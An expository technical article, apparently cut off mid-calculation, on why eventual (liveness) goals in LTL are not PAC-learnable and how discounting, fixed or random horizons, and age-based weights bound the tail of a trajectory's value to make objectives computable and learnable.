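# Discounting and fixed horizons as ways to make eventual goals computable

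## Eventual goals and why no finite record settles them

An eventual goal is a goal that something happen at some time, with no deadline. "The parcel arrives" and "the program halts" are examples, provided no date is added. A parcel that has not arrived may still come tomorrow, so no record of the past, however long, proves that the goal has failed. This is a particular problem for designers of artificial agents, because an agent has to choose its actions, and often has to learn how its surroundings work, from finite records alone. Designers commonly replace the eventual goal with a discounted or time-limited one, which is a different goal but one that a computer can evaluate from a finite record.

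### Trajectories, policies and value

*On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025), a doctoral thesis at MIT, gives a small example. A robot stands in the corner of a floor of square tiles. It should reach the one tile with a flag and avoid the tiles that are under water. At each step it stays where it is or tries to move to a neighbouring tile, and with probability 0.1 a move slips and takes it in a random direction.

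The usual model for such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states (here, the tiles the robot can stand on), a finite set of actions, a starting state and, for every state and action, fixed probabilities for the next state. A policy is a rule that turns the history so far into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Running a policy forever produces a trajectory, which is an infinite sequence of states and actions. A prefix is a finite initial part of a trajectory, and an engineer watching the robot only ever sees prefixes.

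An objective κ assigns a number to each complete trajectory w. Slips make the trajectory random, so a single policy π can produce many different ones, and its value is the average of κ over all of them, weighted by their probabilities:

V(π) = E[κ(w)]

For a goal that a trajectory either meets or misses, κ is 1 or 0 respectively, and the average of κ is the probability that the policy meets the goal. A policy that gets the robot to the flag in 97 runs out of 100 has value 0.97, no matter how long the runs take. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, and ε-optimal if its value falls short of the optimum by at most ε.

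### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists trying to prove programs correct encountered goals of this kind well before the builders of learning agents did. In 1977, Leslie Lamport informally distinguished safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave a formal definition of liveness alongside a formal definition of safety.

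On their definitions, a goal is a safety goal if every trajectory σ that violates it has a prefix, consisting of its first i steps for some number i, such that every continuation of that prefix also violates the goal. "Never step on water" is a safety goal because once the robot has stepped on water, nothing it does later can undo the violation. However long the robot has stayed dry, it could still step on water next. A prefix can therefore refute this goal but never confirm it, as is usual for safety goals that have no deadline.

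A goal is a liveness goal if every finite prefix of a run has at least one continuation that meets the goal. Alpern and Schneider's examples include termination (the program halts at some point) and starvation freedom (a process makes progress infinitely often). Starvation freedom is not achieved at any single moment, because it requires an endless series of events. The definition requires only that a suitable continuation exist as a sequence of states, not that a particular robot on a particular floor could still bring it about. A robot that has fallen into a pit it cannot leave will never reach the flag, but we cannot tell this from the list of tiles it has visited without also knowing about the pit.

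Many goals are neither safety goals nor liveness goals. "Reach the flag and never step on water" combines one of each, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every goal can be split into a safety goal and a liveness goal that a trajectory must both meet. The safety part contains all trajectories with no prefix that rules out the original goal. The liveness part contains the trajectories that meet the original goal, plus those that the safety part excludes. The only trajectories in both sets are those that meet the original goal. The safety part accounts for every violation that a finite record can reveal, so no finite record can refute the liveness part.

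Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for writing such goals. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for checking programs, and researchers later used it to specify tasks for learning agents. Its two most useful operators are F ("eventually") and G ("always"). F *goal* is true of a trajectory if *goal* holds at some step, and G *up* is true if *up* holds at every step. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the robot's whole task is F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water*. The operators can also be nested, as in G F *check*, which means that every step is followed by another check at some later step.

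| Goal | In LTL | Can a prefix confirm it? | Can a prefix refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flag | F *goal* | yes | no |
| Never step on water | G ¬*water* | no | yes |
| Reach the flag and never step on water | F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water* | no | yes |
| Run a health check again and again | G F *check* | no | no |
| Swing a pendulum up and then keep it up forever | F G *up* | no | no |
| Reach the flag within 15 steps | a long formula built with X, "at the next step" | yes | yes |

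Only the last row has a deadline. If fifteen steps pass without the flag, the goal has failed at that point, so by Alpern and Schneider's definition the deadline has turned a liveness goal into a safety goal. A prefix can also confirm that the goal has been met. The standard term for such goals is "finitary", meaning that there is a number H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps either both meet the goal or both miss it.

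### A value that jumps at infinity

The problem with F *goal* shows in its scores. A trajectory scores 1 if it reaches the flag, whether at step 3 or step three million, and 0 if it never does.

Let w∞ be a trajectory on which the robot wanders forever without finding the flag, and let wₙ be a trajectory that is identical to w∞ until step n, when the robot reaches the flag. A standard distance between two infinite sequences is 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of the prefix they share, so wₙ approaches w∞ as n grows. By this measure, w₁₀₀₀ and w∞ are 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ apart. Yet every wₙ scores 1 and w∞ scores 0, which is the largest difference the scale allows.

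Someone who has seen only a prefix of a trajectory knows the score is 1 if the flag appears in it. If the flag does not appear, the score could still be 0 or 1, whether the prefix is ten steps long or ten billion. The safest guess is then one half, which could be off by one half, and watching longer does not reduce that possible error until the flag appears. An objective is approximable if, for any trajectory and any margin of error, a long enough prefix fixes the objective's value to within that margin. F *goal* is not approximable, and neither is G ¬*water*, because a prefix without water also leaves both scores possible.

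Averaging sometimes helps, because the value of a policy is an expectation over many trajectories and a single freak trajectory hardly affects it. If the robot has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding the flag in every block of a hundred steps, the probability that it is still looking after k blocks is at most 0.99 to the power k, which tends to zero at a known rate. But this bound depends on knowing beforehand that the environment gives the robot at least that 1 per cent chance.

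Without such a fact, the jump reappears in the probability of success. If each step independently brings success with probability p, the probability of success over an unlimited run is 1 when p is one in a million and 0 when p is zero. Over 1,000 steps, the two probabilities are about 0.001 and 0, a negligible difference for most purposes. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) note in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that a small change in the transition probabilities makes only a small change in a discounted or finite-horizon value, whereas the probability of meeting an LTL goal over an unlimited run can be sensitive to such a change. This matters to an agent that has to estimate the transition probabilities from experience, because its estimates will always be slightly wrong.

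### What it takes to learn a goal

In reinforcement learning an agent starts without the transition probabilities and has to find a good policy by trying actions and seeing what follows. Bad luck in the trials can always mislead it, so theorists ask for a policy that is nearly optimal with high probability. Their name for this standard is PAC, for "probably approximately correct", and it goes back to work by Leslie Valiant in 1984. The user picks two small numbers, ε and δ. The algorithm observes N transitions and outputs a policy, which must satisfy

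P( V(learned policy) ≥ V(optimal policy) − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the permitted shortfall and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. An objective is PAC-learnable if some algorithm keeps the shortfall within ε with probability at least 1 − δ in every MDP, using a number of samples N that depends only on ε, δ, the number of states and the number of actions. Yang explains that N cannot depend on the transition probabilities because the algorithm does not know them, so a user could not calculate N to decide when to stop sampling.

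Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, used two tiny environments to show that F *goal* fails this test. Both have a starting state g, a goal state h and a trap q, and the agent can never leave h or q. In g, the agent can take action a₁ or a₂. In the first environment, a₁ leads to h with probability p and a₂ leads to q with probability p. In the second, the effects of the two actions are swapped. In both environments, each action leaves the agent in g with probability 1 − p.

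An agent that knew which environment it was in would repeat the right action until it worked, and would reach the goal with probability 1 however small p was. A learning algorithm has to discover which action is right, and it cannot tell the two actions apart until it has seen at least one exit from g. A lower bound on N follows from this in four steps.

1. For any policy at all, the probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1. Sooner or later the agent leaves g, and the action it takes at that moment leads to the goal in exactly one of them. So for ε below one half no policy is ε-optimal in both. Choosing by coin toss gives a success probability of one half in each, which is near-optimal in neither.
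2. If every sample from g has ended back in g, the data are equally probable in both environments. Whatever the algorithm then outputs, in at least one of the two environments its chance of being near-optimal is no better than one half.
3. The probability that N samples reveal no exit is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In that environment, then, the algorithm fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ.
4. The PAC standard allows failure with probability at most δ. Setting ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ and solving for N gives

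N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, the bound is 22 samples at p = 0.1, about 23,000 at p = 0.0001 and about 2.3 million at p = 0.000001. N must be roughly 2.3/p. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no N chosen in advance is large enough. A user who stops after a million samples will have seen no exit 37 per cent of the time if p is one in a million, and almost always if p is one in a billion. Better exploration does not avoid the bound, which holds even for an algorithm with a simulator that can sample any action in any state.

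The difficulty arises because the goal has no deadline. With unlimited time, an agent that doesn't know about the rare exit can lose the entire value. If it has 1,000 steps to reach h and p is one in a million, even the right action succeeds only about one time in a thousand. Choosing the wrong action then loses about 0.001, which is well within any ordinary ε, so the same ignorance does no harm.

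Safety goals without a deadline have the same weakness. Perez and colleagues use an example, adapted from work by Alur and others, in which the goal is to stay in the starting state forever. One action always keeps the agent there, and the other makes it leave with probability p. Repeating the second action has value 0 for every p above zero, but the agent cannot tell the two actions apart until it first leaves the state.

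### Which goals escape

Yang and colleagues extended the argument from F *goal* to all of LTL. They proved that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps decides it.

For the negative half, they show that every other LTL goal has a trajectory whose verdict is never settled at any finite point. The trajectory enters a loop. Repeating the loop forever gives one verdict, but a suitable departure after any number of rounds gives the opposite one. For F *goal*, the loop is wandering without finding the flag, and the departure is finding it. For G ¬*water*, the loop is staying dry, and the departure is stepping in water. Given such a loop, one can build a pair of environments like the two above, in which an exit of probability p decides between success and failure, and the same lower bound applies. The construction works for each non-finitary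 goal, which is the main advance over a result that Alur and colleagues reached at about the same time, showing only that some safety goal is unlearnable.

The positive half, that a goal is learnable if H steps decide it, is easier to prove. A designer can include the relevant history in the state, give a reward of 1 when the goal is met within H steps, and use an existing algorithm for finite-horizon rewards with a PAC guarantee. The goal "reach the flag without touching water" is not learnable in this sense, but adding a limit of 15 steps makes it learnable.

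Yang and colleagues also ran algorithms that other groups had designed for LTL goals, in fifteen combinations of reward scheme and learning method. In the two-action environment they set ε = 0.1, lowered p in five stages from 0.1 to 0.001, and allowed up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the probability of ending with a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the samples accumulated, and the rise came later for smaller p. They describe the growth in the samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate as exponential, but their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p, from about 15 samples to about 1,600 over the range they tried. A simulation of this size could not show that learning is impossible, and the algorithms did learn. But a user who does not know p cannot tell how many samples the algorithm needs, and so cannot tell whether it has finished learning.

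The theorem matters less the more a designer knows about the environment. It covers algorithms that must work in every environment, and the difficulty does not arise in a fully known one. Perez and colleagues argue that the number of states and actions is a poor measure of how hard an environment is to learn, and they add the ε-recurrence time as a further measure. For a given policy, this is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the trajectory enters a group of states that it will never leave and visits each of them twice. The MDP's ε-recurrence time is the largest such number over all policies that depend only on the current state. In the two-action environment with p = 0.0001 and ε = 0.1, it is about 23,000 steps.

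An algorithm given this number can learn any LTL goal from a polynomial number of samples. It treats each action it has not yet tried often enough as if it led straight to success, so the policy it computes keeps returning to those actions. A known minimum for the nonzero transition probabilities also works, because it gives an upper bound on the recurrence time.

This works when the designer knows the machinery well, as with a factory arm whose failure rates the maker has measured. It does not help in unfamiliar surroundings, because the number has to come from outside the record. However many transitions an agent has observed, there may be a rarer one it has not yet seen. Designers who cannot supply the number usually change the goal.

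Discounting sets no deadline but multiplies the weight of success by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With a fixed horizon, the designer chooses a final step H, and nothing after it counts.

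## How discounting and a fixed horizon bound the tail

The tail of a trajectory is everything after a given step, or the total that those steps contribute to the value. With F *goal*, the tail can still contribute 1, however long the robot has already searched. Discounting shrinks the largest possible contribution at a known rate, and a fixed horizon cuts it to zero after step H.

### The tail bound

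Suppose an agent receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1 at each step t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. Geometric discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so the value of the trajectory is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An observer who has seen the first H steps knows the first H terms exactly. The remaining terms add nothing if every later reward is 0. They add the most if every later reward is 1, and then they form a geometric series:

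γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ / (1 − γ)

The true value therefore lies between the sum so far and that sum plus γᴴ/(1 − γ). To bring the gap down to a chosen error ε, set γᴴ/(1 − γ) ≤ ε and solve for H:

H ≥ ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ)

The effective horizon is the smallest whole number that satisfies this. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the numerator is ln 10,000, or about 9.21, and the denominator is about 0.01005, so the effective horizon is 917 steps. If rewards can be as large as R instead of 1, ε/R replaces ε, as in a lemma of *Quantum policy gradient algorithms* (2022).

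Each further decimal place of precision adds only 229 steps to the horizon at γ = 0.99. Moving γ closer to 1 lengthens the horizon much more, because ln(1/γ) is then roughly 1 − γ and the horizon grows a little faster than 1/(1 − γ). With the same ε, the horizon is 66 steps for γ = 0.9 and 11,508 steps for γ = 0.999.

The agent need not stop at the effective horizon. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) analyses a learning method that plans for the whole infinite sum. Only the proof uses a truncated horizon, to show that ignoring the tail changes any policy's value by at most a small amount.

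The bound holds on every trajectory, whatever the transition probabilities, whereas the averaging argument for F *goal* required some advance knowledge of them. It also holds however the rewards are generated. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, apply it to reward machines, which are small automata that read the trajectory and assign rewards based on what has happened so far. Their procedure computes H from the desired error, γ and the largest reward, then adds up only the first H discounted rewards. Discounted reward is therefore approximable, and they also prove that every objective computable in this way is learnable.

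### "Very late" moves close to "never"

The discounted version of F *goal* scores a trajectory γᵀ if the robot first reaches the flag at step T, and 0 if it never does. After H steps without the flag, the score can be at most γᴴ. The factor 1/(1 − γ) no longer appears because the flag adds to the score only once, whereas a stream of rewards can add to it at every remaining step. For γ = 0.99, the observer now needs to watch 459 steps for the bound to fall below ε = 0.01.

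Discounting removes the jump at infinity. With γ = 0.99, the trajectory w₁₀₀₀, which reaches the flag at step 1,000, scores about 0.00004 instead of 1, and w∞, which wanders forever, still scores 0. Any two trajectories that share their first H steps now have scores at most γᴴ apart, so the later a trajectory reaches the flag, the closer its score is to that of never reaching it. But a successful trajectory's score now depends on how quickly it reaches the flag. It scores 0.37 if it arrives at step 100 and just under 0.01 if it arrives at step 459.

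A fixed horizon handles the jump more bluntly, by treating a late arrival as no arrival. The score is 1 if the robot reaches the flag within H steps and 0 otherwise, so every wₙ with n greater than H scores the same as w∞. The score still jumps, but now between arrival at step H and arrival at step H + 1. An observer can tell which side a trajectory falls on after watching H steps, so the error is then exactly zero.

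Geometric discounting and a fixed horizon both assign weights to time steps. Geometric discounting gives step t the weight γᵗ, while a fixed horizon gives weight 1 to every step up to H and weight 0 to the rest. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore uses one definition for both, in which the remaining weight reaches zero at some step under a fixed horizon but never does under geometric discounting.

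### A horizon of random length

Discounting is also equivalent, in expectation, to a horizon of random length. Suppose that after each step the run ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent has done. The reward at step t counts only if the run continues after each of the t earlier steps, which has probability γᵗ. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted value. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give this identity in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, taking it from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook. With γ = 0.99, the run lasts 100 steps on average. The effective horizon is several times longer because it has to cover unusually long runs.

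When the goal is to reach a target, the discounted score is the probability of reaching it before the random end. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) covers the case where the agent must also avoid certain states. Maximizing the discounted objective then means maximizing the probability of reaching the target before either a forbidden state or the random end. The robot's task of reaching the flag without touching water is an example.

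Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, built random endings into a logic called geometric LTL (GLTL), which keeps the operators of LTL but gives each a constant probability of expiring at every step. The expiring version of F *goal* is true if the robot reaches the flag before the operator expires. If the operator expires with probability 1 − γ per step, it lasts the T steps needed to reach the flag with probability γᵀ, which is exactly the discounted score. The expiring version of G ¬*water* is true if the robot stays dry until the operator expires. A trajectory that first touches water at step T satisfies this formula with probability 1 − γᵀ, and one that never touches water satisfies it with probability 1.

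Expiry also removes the extreme sensitivity to small probabilities. Without it, an agent that should stay in one state forever gets value 0 if the action it repeats has any nonzero probability p of leaving that state. With a 10 per cent chance of expiry per step, Littman and colleagues calculate a success probability of 0.1/(0.1 + p), which is 0.99 for p = 0.001 and declines smoothly as p grows.

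With a fixed horizon, an agent has to keep track of the steps remaining, because the best action may depend on them. A random horizon avoids this when the chance of expiry is the same at every step, because the time already spent doesn't affect how much time is likely to be left. The planner then needs extra states only to record events. One example task in the GLTL paper is to reach a red tile without touching a blue one and then go to a green tile. On a grid of 25 tiles, the environment and the task together need 98 states.

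For formulas with several expiring operators, Yang and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, bound the tail using the fact that once all the operators expire at the same step, nothing later can affect the verdict. If the operators have expiry probabilities θ₁, θ₂, …, the chance that this has not happened within H steps is (1 − θ₁θ₂…)ᴴ, which is their bound. For one operator this is the familiar γᴴ. With two operators that each expire with probability 0.01, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 by this bound takes about 46,000 steps, compared with 459 for one operator. The bound is very loose because it holds for every formula, including those with nested operators. In "reach the flag and never step on water", both operators start at once, so it is enough that each has expired at some point, not necessarily at the same step. The chance that at least one is still running after H steps is at most 2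 × 0.99ᴴ, so 528 steps suffice.

In some applications the random end is a real event. Dewanto and Gallagher mention a robot that someone switches off and an engine that fails in bad weather. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) argues that reading γ as the probability of surviving each step gives it a meaning, which the usual explanation, that discounting keeps an infinite sum finite, does not. Its example is an industrial process that a controller samples once an hour and that has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, or about 175,000 steps, so γ has to be about 0.999998. At that value the effective horizon for a single event, with ε = 0.01, is about 258 years, so the tail bound still holds but is of little practical use. With hourly steps, a γ of 0.99 would describe a machine that lasts 100 hours on average. A designer who picks γ to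 make the computation short may therefore be modelling a system with a much shorter life than the real one.

The random end also doesn't depend on what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate when termination depends on the state or the action. For example, a robot at the water's edge is more likely to be lost than one in the middle of a dry floor.

Averaging over a random end can also hide a later failure. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the requirement that a system be intact with high probability at every future step with a single condition, that it be intact at a random, geometrically distributed step. Any system that meets the original requirement also meets the single condition, at a suitably chosen probability level, but the reverse is not true. For example, a system that is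 certain to survive until step m and then certain to fail is intact at the random step with probability 1 − γᵐ, which is close to 1 when m is large.

### When the bound fails

The derivation assumed that no reward exceeds 1. If rewards instead grow in proportion to t, or to any fixed power of t, the effective horizon lengthens but the value stays finite, because γᵗ eventually falls faster than the power rises. Growth by a constant percentage can make the value infinite. With γ = 0.99 and rewards that grow by 1 per cent per step, the discounted reward shrinks by only 0.01 per cent per step, and the effective horizon for ε = 0.01 rises from 917 steps to about 138,000. At 2 per cent, the discounted rewards grow and their sum is infinite.

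A reward that grows like 1/γᵗ exactly cancels the discount. If the robot receives a reward of 1/γᵀ for reaching the flag at step T, the discounted value is γᵀ × 1/γᵀ = 1 whenever it arrives, and 0 if it never does. These are the same values as for F *goal*, including the jump at infinity between arriving very late and never arriving.

The bound also fails if the weights shrink too slowly, as hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + κt) do. Economists often use these weights to describe human choices, with a larger κ meaning steeper discounting. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, explain how such weights can arise when the end time is random. Any weighting that falls from 1 to 0 can serve as the probability of surviving until time t. A constant, known risk of ending gives geometric weights. If the risk is constant but unknown to the agent,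 each step survived is evidence that the risk is small, and for a standard prior the survival probability is hyperbolic.

With κ = 1, the hyperbolic weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first million add up to about 14.4, but the rest still have an infinite sum, so a prefix puts no limit on the value of a stream of rewards. The same weights do limit the value of a single event. An event at step T is worth 1/(1 + T), so after 99 steps without it, at most 0.01 remains. The weights only need to tend to zero for an event because it uses just one of them, whereas a stream can use all the remaining weights, so their sum must tend to zero.

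Weights of 1/t², counting steps from 1, pass both tests. Since 1/t² is less than 1/(t − 1) − 1/t, the weights after step H add up to less than

(1/H − 1/(H + 1)) + (1/(H + 1) − 1/(H + 2)) + … = 1/H

The table gives the number of steps after which the tail is no larger than the stated error, for rewards of at most 1.

| Weights | Stream, error 0.01 | Stream, error 0.0001 | Single event, error 0.01 | Single event, error 0.0001 |
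|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵗ | 917 | 1,375 | 459 | 917 |
| 1/t² | 100 | 10,000 | 9 | 99 |
| 1/(1 + t) | never | never | 99 | 9,999 |
| Fixed horizon of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The total weight is 100 in the geometric row and about 1.6 in the 1/t² row, so the change along a row is more informative than the difference between rows. A hundredfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many steps with 1/t² weights, but 458 additional steps with geometric weights.

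Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that raising the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + κt) to any power β above 1 makes their sum finite. Schultheis and colleagues prove the corresponding result in continuous time. However, the sum can still converge too slowly to be useful. With β = 1.1 and κ = 1, the tail after H steps is about 10/H⁰·¹, so reducing it to 0.01 takes around 10³⁰ steps.

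Lattimore and Hutter also allow weights with an infinite sum, or no discounting at all, if the environment's rewards die away. This keeps values finite but does not guarantee an effective horizon. If the flag gives a reward of 1 once and there is no discounting, the total never exceeds 1, but the full reward may still be to come after any number of steps without the flag.

### A horizon that grows with age

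Geometric weights give an agent the same effective horizon throughout its life. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, objects that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. He writes that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an agent that could take a reward of 4 at any step, or forgo it for five steps and collect 1,000 on the sixth. With a discount factor γ of 0.4 or below, the agent always took the 4 and earned 792 in 200 steps, while at 0.6 or above it waited and earned 33,000.

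Hutter attaches the weights to the agent's age instead of to the delay, an approach he had introduced in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, to get rid of a fixed end point. Step k of the agent's life has a weight dₖ, and the weights can be any positive numbers with a finite sum. Let Dₖ be the sum of all weights from step k onwards. The value at age k is

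Vₖ = (dₖrₖ + dₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …) / Dₖ

Dividing by Dₖ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every age. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of steps it takes to use up half of the remaining weight. For geometric weights with γ = 0.99, this is 69 steps at every age.

He recommends weights of 1/k². The nearly identical weights 1/(k(k + 1)) make the arithmetic simpler, because Dₖ is then exactly 1/k. Half the remaining weight is gone by age 2k, so the horizon equals the agent's age. An agent gives half its remaining weight to the next 10 steps at age 10, and to the next 1,000 steps at age 1,000. The designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance, and because each step's weight stays the same as the agent ages, the agent has no reason to abandon its earlier plans.

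Hutter also argues that geometric discounting can limit learning. A gambler who discounts geometrically and chooses among slot machines with unknown odds may settle permanently on an inferior machine, even when playing optimally, because the benefit of further testing is too far in the future. With 1/k² weights, an optimal player eventually does as well as one who knew the odds from the start. Hutter adds that people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. The comparison is appealing, but it gives little reason to design machines the same way.

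These weights put half of their total on the agent's very first step, so the agent is most short-sighted when it knows least. That is dangerous if early mistakes are permanent, and Hutter stresses that some losses in the real world are irreversible. Starting the count at k = 1,000 would help, but it would bring back a time scale chosen in advance. Planning also becomes harder because the weights become so small as the agent ages. For power weights, Lamont and colleagues had to raise the number of samples in their planning algorithm from 10,000 to 100,000 for this reason. Some theory also does not apply to these weights. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results beyond geometric discounting only to weights that fall faster than a geometric sequence, for which the effective horizon stays below a fixed limit at every age.

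Hutter's main theorem compares the discounted value Vₖ with the average reward over the first m steps, (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m. Suppose the weights never increase from one step to the next. If the average converges as m grows and Vₖ converges as k grows, their limits are equal. The only assumption about the environment is that rewards are bounded.

Either limit can fail to exist, though. Suppose the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for three, 0 for four, and so on. The average tends to one half. Under geometric weights, Vₖ keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1, because the runs eventually outgrow the fixed horizon. Under 1/(k(k + 1)) weights, the horizon grows faster than the runs, and Vₖ also tends to one half. If the runs instead double in length each time, the average itself has no limit. Hutter proves that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, Vₖ has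 a limit whenever the average does, and that if it grows at most in proportion to age, the average has a limit whenever Vₖ does. Weights such as 1/k² satisfy both conditions, so with them either limit exists exactly when the other does.

For an eventual goal, the original difficulty returns in both limits. Suppose the flag gives a reward of 1 at every step from the robot's arrival onwards. The long-run average and the limit of Vₖ are then both 1 if the robot ever arrives, however late, and 0 if it never does. The tail bound applies to the value at a fixed age, not to the limit as the age grows.

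## What becomes computable and learnable, and what does not

The tail bound lets an observer read a discounted or time-limited value off a prefix, to within a chosen error. Yang and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, prove that any objective with this property is also learnable. Their condition is uniform continuity. An objective κ is uniformly continuous if for every error ε there is a number of steps H such that

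|κ(w) − κ(w′)| ≤ ε whenever w and w′ share their first H steps

The same H has to work for every trajectory. For the discounted version of F *goal* with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, H is 459. F *goal* itself has no suitable H for any ε below 1, because its value is 1 if the trajectory reaches the goal at any step, however late, and 0 if it never does.

With finitely many states and actions, approximability is equivalent to having a single horizon H for each ε, even though it allows the prefix length to vary from one trajectory to the next. Suppose that for some ε no single H works. Then for every H there is an "unsettled" prefix of that length, one with two continuations whose values differ by more than ε. Any shorter part of an unsettled prefix is also unsettled, so these prefixes form a tree with branches of every length. Because there are finitely many states and actions, only finitely many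 branches leave each point, so the tree contains an infinite path by Kőnig's lemma. No prefix of that trajectory fixes the value to within ε/2, so the objective is not approximable.

### From continuity to learning

The proof of learnability turns the objective into an ordinary reward problem with a fixed horizon.

1. Take the H that uniform continuity provides for an error of ε/3.
2. Pick any state and any action. Replace everything after step H with endless repetition of that pair, and let κ̃(w) be the value that κ gives to the resulting sequence. The environment need not be able to produce the repetition, because κ assigns a value to every sequence. On every trajectory, κ̃ is within ε/3 of κ, and it depends only on the first H steps.
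3. Treat the whole history so far as the current state. Give a reward of 0 before step H and a reward of κ̃ at step H. The reward now depends only on the current state, as standard algorithms require.
4. Run a known PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards. Yang and colleagues use one called ORLC, which Christoph Dann and others published in 2019. Ask it for a policy within ε/3 of the best for κ̃.

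The learned policy is then within ε of the best for κ. One third of ε covers the learner's shortfall, and the other two thirds cover possible errors from κ̃ overstating the learned policy's value and understating the best policy's. The paper divides ε into two parts instead of three and so misses one of these errors, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

The number of samples is finite but can be enormous. A floor of 25 tiles with five actions has 125 state–action pairs, and so about 10⁹⁶² possible histories of 459 steps. Some definitions of PAC-learnability require the number of samples to grow only polynomially. Yang and colleagues drop that requirement because they want to determine what can be learned at all. For most objectives in use, a designer can replace the full history with a short summary, such as whether the robot has already touched water.

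The two-action environment from the impossibility proof for F *goal*, in which each action leaves the starting state with probability p, shows what discounting changes. Under discounting, repeating the right action is worth

pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99, even the best policy is worth less than 0.01 whenever p is below about 1 in 9,800, so any policy is within the permitted shortfall of ε = 0.01. If exits are more common, about 29,400 samples will include at least one with probability 95 per cent, and a single exit shows which action is right. About 29,400 samples are therefore enough whatever p is, whereas no number was enough without discounting.

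The difficulty returns gradually as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999 the same calculation gives about 296,000 samples, and each further tenfold reduction in 1 − γ multiplies the number by about ten. This matters for the methods that Yang and colleagues call "LTL-in-the-limit". In the version by Bozkurt and others (2020), an automaton tracks progress towards an LTL goal. Each visit to one of its accepting states earns a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discounts the future by γ₁, while every other state earns nothing and discounts by γ₂. The objective is learnable for any fixed pair of factors below 1, but the best policy for that objective is certain to be best for the original LTL goal only in the limit as the factors approach 1, which a learner can't reach.

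### Finding the horizon automatically

The argument so far assumes that someone can supply H and evaluate κ exactly. Yang and colleagues remove both assumptions for computable objectives. An objective is computable if a program can read any trajectory one step at a time and, given any number n, stop and print a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the trajectory's value. A program that stops has read only finitely many steps, so every computable objective is approximable and therefore uniformly continuous.

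A search can also find the horizon H by running the program. It starts with H = 1 and runs the program on every sequence of length H. If the program tries to read beyond step H on any of them, the search increases H by one and starts again. It ends at the first H for which the program never reads past step H, and the tree argument above guarantees that such an H exists. Two trajectories with the same first H steps then produce the same printed number, so their true values differ by at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. A designer who can write such a program therefore gets a learning algorithm without deriving a tail bound by hand.

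Discounted reward is computable only if the discount factor γ is computable. Some numbers between 0 and 1 have digits that no program can generate. If γ were one of them, no program could compute discounted reward, even though it would still be uniformly continuous.

Neither condition is necessary for learnability. Yang and colleagues give an objective on sequences of the letters a and b that scores 0 for the single sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a grow by one each time, and 1 for every other sequence. It is not continuous, because a trajectory can follow the special sequence for any number of steps before leaving it. It is still learnable without any samples, because a learner can output a policy that always takes the same action, and such a policy has probability 0 of producing the special sequence in a finite environment. Yang and colleagues claim that all policies are equally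 good for this objective. That is not quite right under their definition of a policy, because a policy with unlimited memory could produce the special sequence if its actions chose the letters.

The authors know of no similar objective in the literature, and they conjecture that their condition covers most or all of the objectives known to be learnable. Among LTL goals, the condition holds for exactly the learnable ones. An LTL goal scores only 0 or 1, so if the scores of two trajectories that share their first H steps differ by less than 1, the scores are equal. The uniformly continuous LTL goals are therefore the finitary ones, which are also the only learnable ones.

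### A known environment needs no discount

The obstacle to learning F *goal* is that the learner does not know the transition probabilities. If the environment is a finite MDP and the designer knows all the transition probabilities, a computer can calculate the highest probability of eventually reaching the goal exactly, without a discount or a deadline.

Suppose an action reaches the flag with probability 0.5, drops the robot into an inescapable pit with probability 0.2 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.3. The chance v of eventual success from repeating the action satisfies

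v = 0.5 + 0.3v

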